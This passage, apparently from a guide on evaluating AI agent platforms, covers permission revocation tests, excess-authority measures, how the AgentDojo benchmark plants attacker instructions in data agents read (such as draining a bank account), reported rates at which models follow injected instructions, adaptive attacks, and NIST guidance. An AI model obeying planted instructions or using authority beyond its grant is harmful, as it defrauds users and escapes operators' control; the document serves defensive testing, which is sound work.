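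The revocation test also needs to check stored data. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can remain after the agent loses access to the source, so testers should ask the agent to quote a file it read before the revocation. If it still can, the operator needs separate limits on how the agent uses and shares saved copies.

### What a clean run leaves untested

A test run in which an agent does only what it should provides no evidence that it lacks excess permissions. Suppose Maria's assistant has a token that can read, send and delete mail and change her mailbox settings. If the assistant only finds the invoices and emails the totals to Alice, the log will look the same as if the token could only read mail and send one message to Alice.

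Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluators to examine both what the agent did and which unauthorised effects remained possible. For the first, evaluators compare each attempt with the grant and count the violations that took effect, the attempts the controls blocked and the permitted plans the controls wrongly rejected. For the second, they look at the permissions the agent never used and at other plans it could have followed.

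In the notation that Zhou and Zhang use for policy translation, the unauthorised effects that remain possible are

α(ℰ(M(P))) \ ⟦P⟧

An agent's excess authority is everything the controls allow that the approved policy doesn't permit. For Maria's assistant, it includes deleting mail, changing settings and writing to anyone except Alice. Testers can look for excess authority by trying operations the policy doesn't permit. They can't try every possible recipient, but they can try a colleague, a stranger and an address that closely resembles Alice's.

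An ordinary run may also involve no timeouts or simultaneous requests, the conditions that expose coordination failures. Zhou and Zhang suggest creating these conditions deliberately. For instance, testers could revoke a grant while two agents are retrying the same purchase, or give an agent a document containing instructions to ask for wider access.

### Measures for comparing results

The results in this table come from an invented test of 200 tasks.

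| Measure | Calculation | Invented result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of permissions used | Permissions used at least once, divided by permissions granted | 6 of 25, or 24% |
| Violations and blocked attempts | Actions outside the grant that took effect, reported beside those that the controls stopped | 3 executed, 57 blocked |
| Wrong refusals | Permitted calls that the controls refused, divided by permitted calls attempted | 40 of 2,000, or 2% |
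| Approvals per task | Approval prompts, divided by all tasks, including failed ones | 90 prompts, or 0.45 per task |
| Time to revoke | Time from the revocation to the last request that any service accepts under the grant | 4 seconds for mail, 5 minutes for the database |

The 24% suggests the platform grants too much, but the figure counts every permission equally. One unused permission to delete the customer database is worse than ten unused permissions to read calendars. Some permissions are also needed only rarely, such as those for closing the books at year-end.

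If the controls block 57 of 60 attempts, each of the three violations still needs its own investigation. A test with no attempts provides no evidence that the controls can block one.

A platform can avoid every violation by refusing all requests, so the violation count means little without the rate of wrong refusals. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an authorization gateway on a small set of banking tasks. Without attacks, the completion rate fell from 100% to 80% because a strict rule blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

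The operator should report the slowest service's revocation time, which is five minutes in this case. An average would hide the delay at the database, where a thief could do the most damage.

### How AgentDojo works

Many of the published results for agent defences come from AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, describe four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. A test works like this:

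1. The environment starts in a known state, with its emails, files or transactions in place.
2. The agent receives a user's task, such as paying a bill described in a file.
3. Something the agent will read contains an attacker's instruction, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.
4. The agent calls tools, which change the environment.
5. Ordinary code inspects the result and decides separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal and whether it achieved the attacker's.

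Debenedetti and colleagues chose ordinary code because an instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model acting as judge.

Within each environment, the benchmark pairs every user task with every attack. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. According to *SecOPD* (2026), version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, 560 of them in the office workspace, up from 240 in the first version. The overall average now depends mainly on office tasks, so a company whose agents make payments should look at the 144 banking pairs separately.

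Researchers usually report how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Task completion scores under attack may not be comparable across papers because the definitions differ. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run only if the agent completes the task without harmful side effects, whereas *SecOPD* counts any run that completes the task, even if the attacker also succeeds.

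### What an AgentDojo score leaves out

AgentDojo measures whether particular attacks work. Its tasks give the agent a goal without specifying its permissions, so an agent that reads a whole mailbox to find one message can still get full marks. A low attack score is therefore weak evidence that the agent stayed within its authority.

An attack can also partly succeed and still score zero. One attack in the travel environment requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the attack counts only if the agent does both, so the recorded success rate was 0%. Muruaga found that some forced calls went through without counting as successful attacks, for example because the agent had not yet read the data the calls needed. *Render Before Reading* (2026) adds a looser score that includes harmful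 attempts with wrong or incomplete inputs.

In 17% of the original pairs, the attack needs no tools beyond those for the user's task, so restricting the agent to those tools doesn't prevent it. The original benchmark also didn't cover users who give the agent several tasks in one session. In such a session, a hidden instruction could tell the agent to wait until it has the tools the attack needs.

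Recent models do well against AgentDojo's standard attack. *aiAuthZ* reports that two 2026 models had an attack success rate of zero on banking tasks without any added defence. But an operator who checked only that rate would have missed seven calls that the models made for the attacker, including payments and two password changes, which the gateway blocked.

Results from other tests are less reassuring. Muruaga cites a public attack arena in which 13 leading models followed malicious instructions in 0.5% to 8.5% of cases, across 272,000 attacks. On the TRAP benchmark, the range for six models was 13% to 43%. These tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show that a model that resists AgentDojo's standard attack can still be vulnerable to others.

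Adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence in use, have shown that a defence's success on a fixed test set is weak evidence that it will stop new attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add adaptive attacks, but many published scores still come from its standard attack.

### Newer benchmarks and changing grants

*AgentDyn* (2026) is a newer benchmark with longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. According to *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDyn requires the agent to adapt its plan and includes helpful instructions from third parties. An agent therefore can't pass by ignoring every instruction it finds in a document, which makes the test closer to real work. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, completed about 80% of tasks on AgentDojo but only 53.4% on AgentDyn. Attacks on it succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo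 and more than four times as often on AgentDyn.

ToolPrivBench tests whether agents choose more powerful tools than they need. Neither benchmark settles how to test a grant that changes during a task, which Zhou and Zhang still list as an open challenge. They propose giving each task an explicit grant and writing separate rules for checking its effects, so that agents could pass with different plans. The tests would then change the grant or the state of a request while the agent worked.

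*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) identifies a failure that such tests should include. Widening a permission can break legitimate work if the agent can use it only a limited number of times. Suppose Maria's assistant may send one message, and only to Alice. An administrator then allows mail to colleagues as well. The assistant uses its one message to send Omar a progress note and can't send Alice the summary.

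Each decision in this example follows the rules, so checking the calls one by one would reveal nothing wrong. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check separately whether a revised policy is safe and whether existing workflows can still finish under it.

### How much 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials, each using a call like those the platform handles every day, and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the testers can't rule out at 95% confidence:

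(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The true failure rate may be anywhere from zero to about 1%. At 10,000 calls a day, a 1% rate would mean 100 daily failures. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives nearly the same upper limit.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at 10,000 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | About 1,400 |
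| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The *aiAuthZ* experiment used 20 pairs per condition, so even its zero is compatible with a substantial failure rate.

Trials are often not fully independent, which raises the limit. *Render Before Reading* combined 130 AgentDojo pairs with seven attack templates, for 910 trials. With no failures in 910 independent trials, the limit would be 0.33%. If all seven templates always succeeded or failed together on a given pair, there would effectively be only 130 trials, and the limit would be 2.3%.

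Attackers violate the independence assumption more seriously because they choose what to try next. Random tests estimate what share of wordings work, but an attacker needs only one. If 1% of wordings work, an attacker who tries 300 random ones has about a 95% chance of finding one. The attacker can then reuse it against every customer with a similar agent, and the failure rate on those tasks may jump from 1% to nearly 100%. Testers should therefore have time to study the defence and change their attacks, and should report the worst result they find as well as the average.

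Repeating a test is less useful when the control follows fixed rules. If an API rejects Maria's copied token once, it will probably reject the same request 299 more times. Trying the token at 300 different API addresses is more useful, since one of them may lack the check.

### What an outside reviewer can audit against

Ideally, an outside reviewer would compare the platform with a published list of controls for agents, but NIST has not yet produced one. NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, contains security controls for all kinds of systems, and an overlay adapts them to one kind. NIST's project for AI overlays began as COSAiS (Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems) and became COSIS in October 2026, after the government switched to the term "super intelligence".

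NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes five use cases, including single agents and systems of several agents. By early December, the project page had an outline for only one of them, predictive AI. A reviewer can still check access control and logging against SP 800-53, but has to decide how those controls apply to delegation and prompt injection.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry standards, open protocols and research on agent identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). NIST plans voluntary guidelines and security evaluations under it, so there are no requirements yet to test a platform against.

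CAISI's earlier experiments with hijacked agents are another reason not to rely on a fixed checklist. The centre found that evaluators need to adapt their tests to anticipate weaknesses they may not know about, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST launched a testbed in July that evaluates models on sequestered data. Withholding the test data prevents developers from tuning a model to the answers, but the tests still have to change as attacks do.

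The most practical federal document for a reviewer is probably *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies recommend attacking both controls and monitors in tests, and bringing in independent auditors. Before restarting agents after an incident, an operator should confirm that logging, network limits and shutdown work.

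These practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition of a "control incident" excludes actions caused by prompt injection, because an adversary instructed the agent. Forwarding Maria's bank messages would therefore not count, although it could still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Parnes adds that the recommended monitoring leaves out identity, OAuth grants and API tokens, which are much of what a reviewer of an agent platform has to check.

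NIST's ten tenets for agent identity fill part of this gap, but they are design principles, and the NCCoE has not yet published its practice guide. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) offers another set of principles for agent identity. Reviewers can use the draft taxonomy by Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, to name attacks consistently, though it doesn't include a set of controls.

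Until NIST publishes an overlay for agents, a reviewer can report which tests the platform passed, when, and with which model, tools and grants. The reviewer should choose the marker phrases and log entries, because an operator could prepare for any it chose itself.
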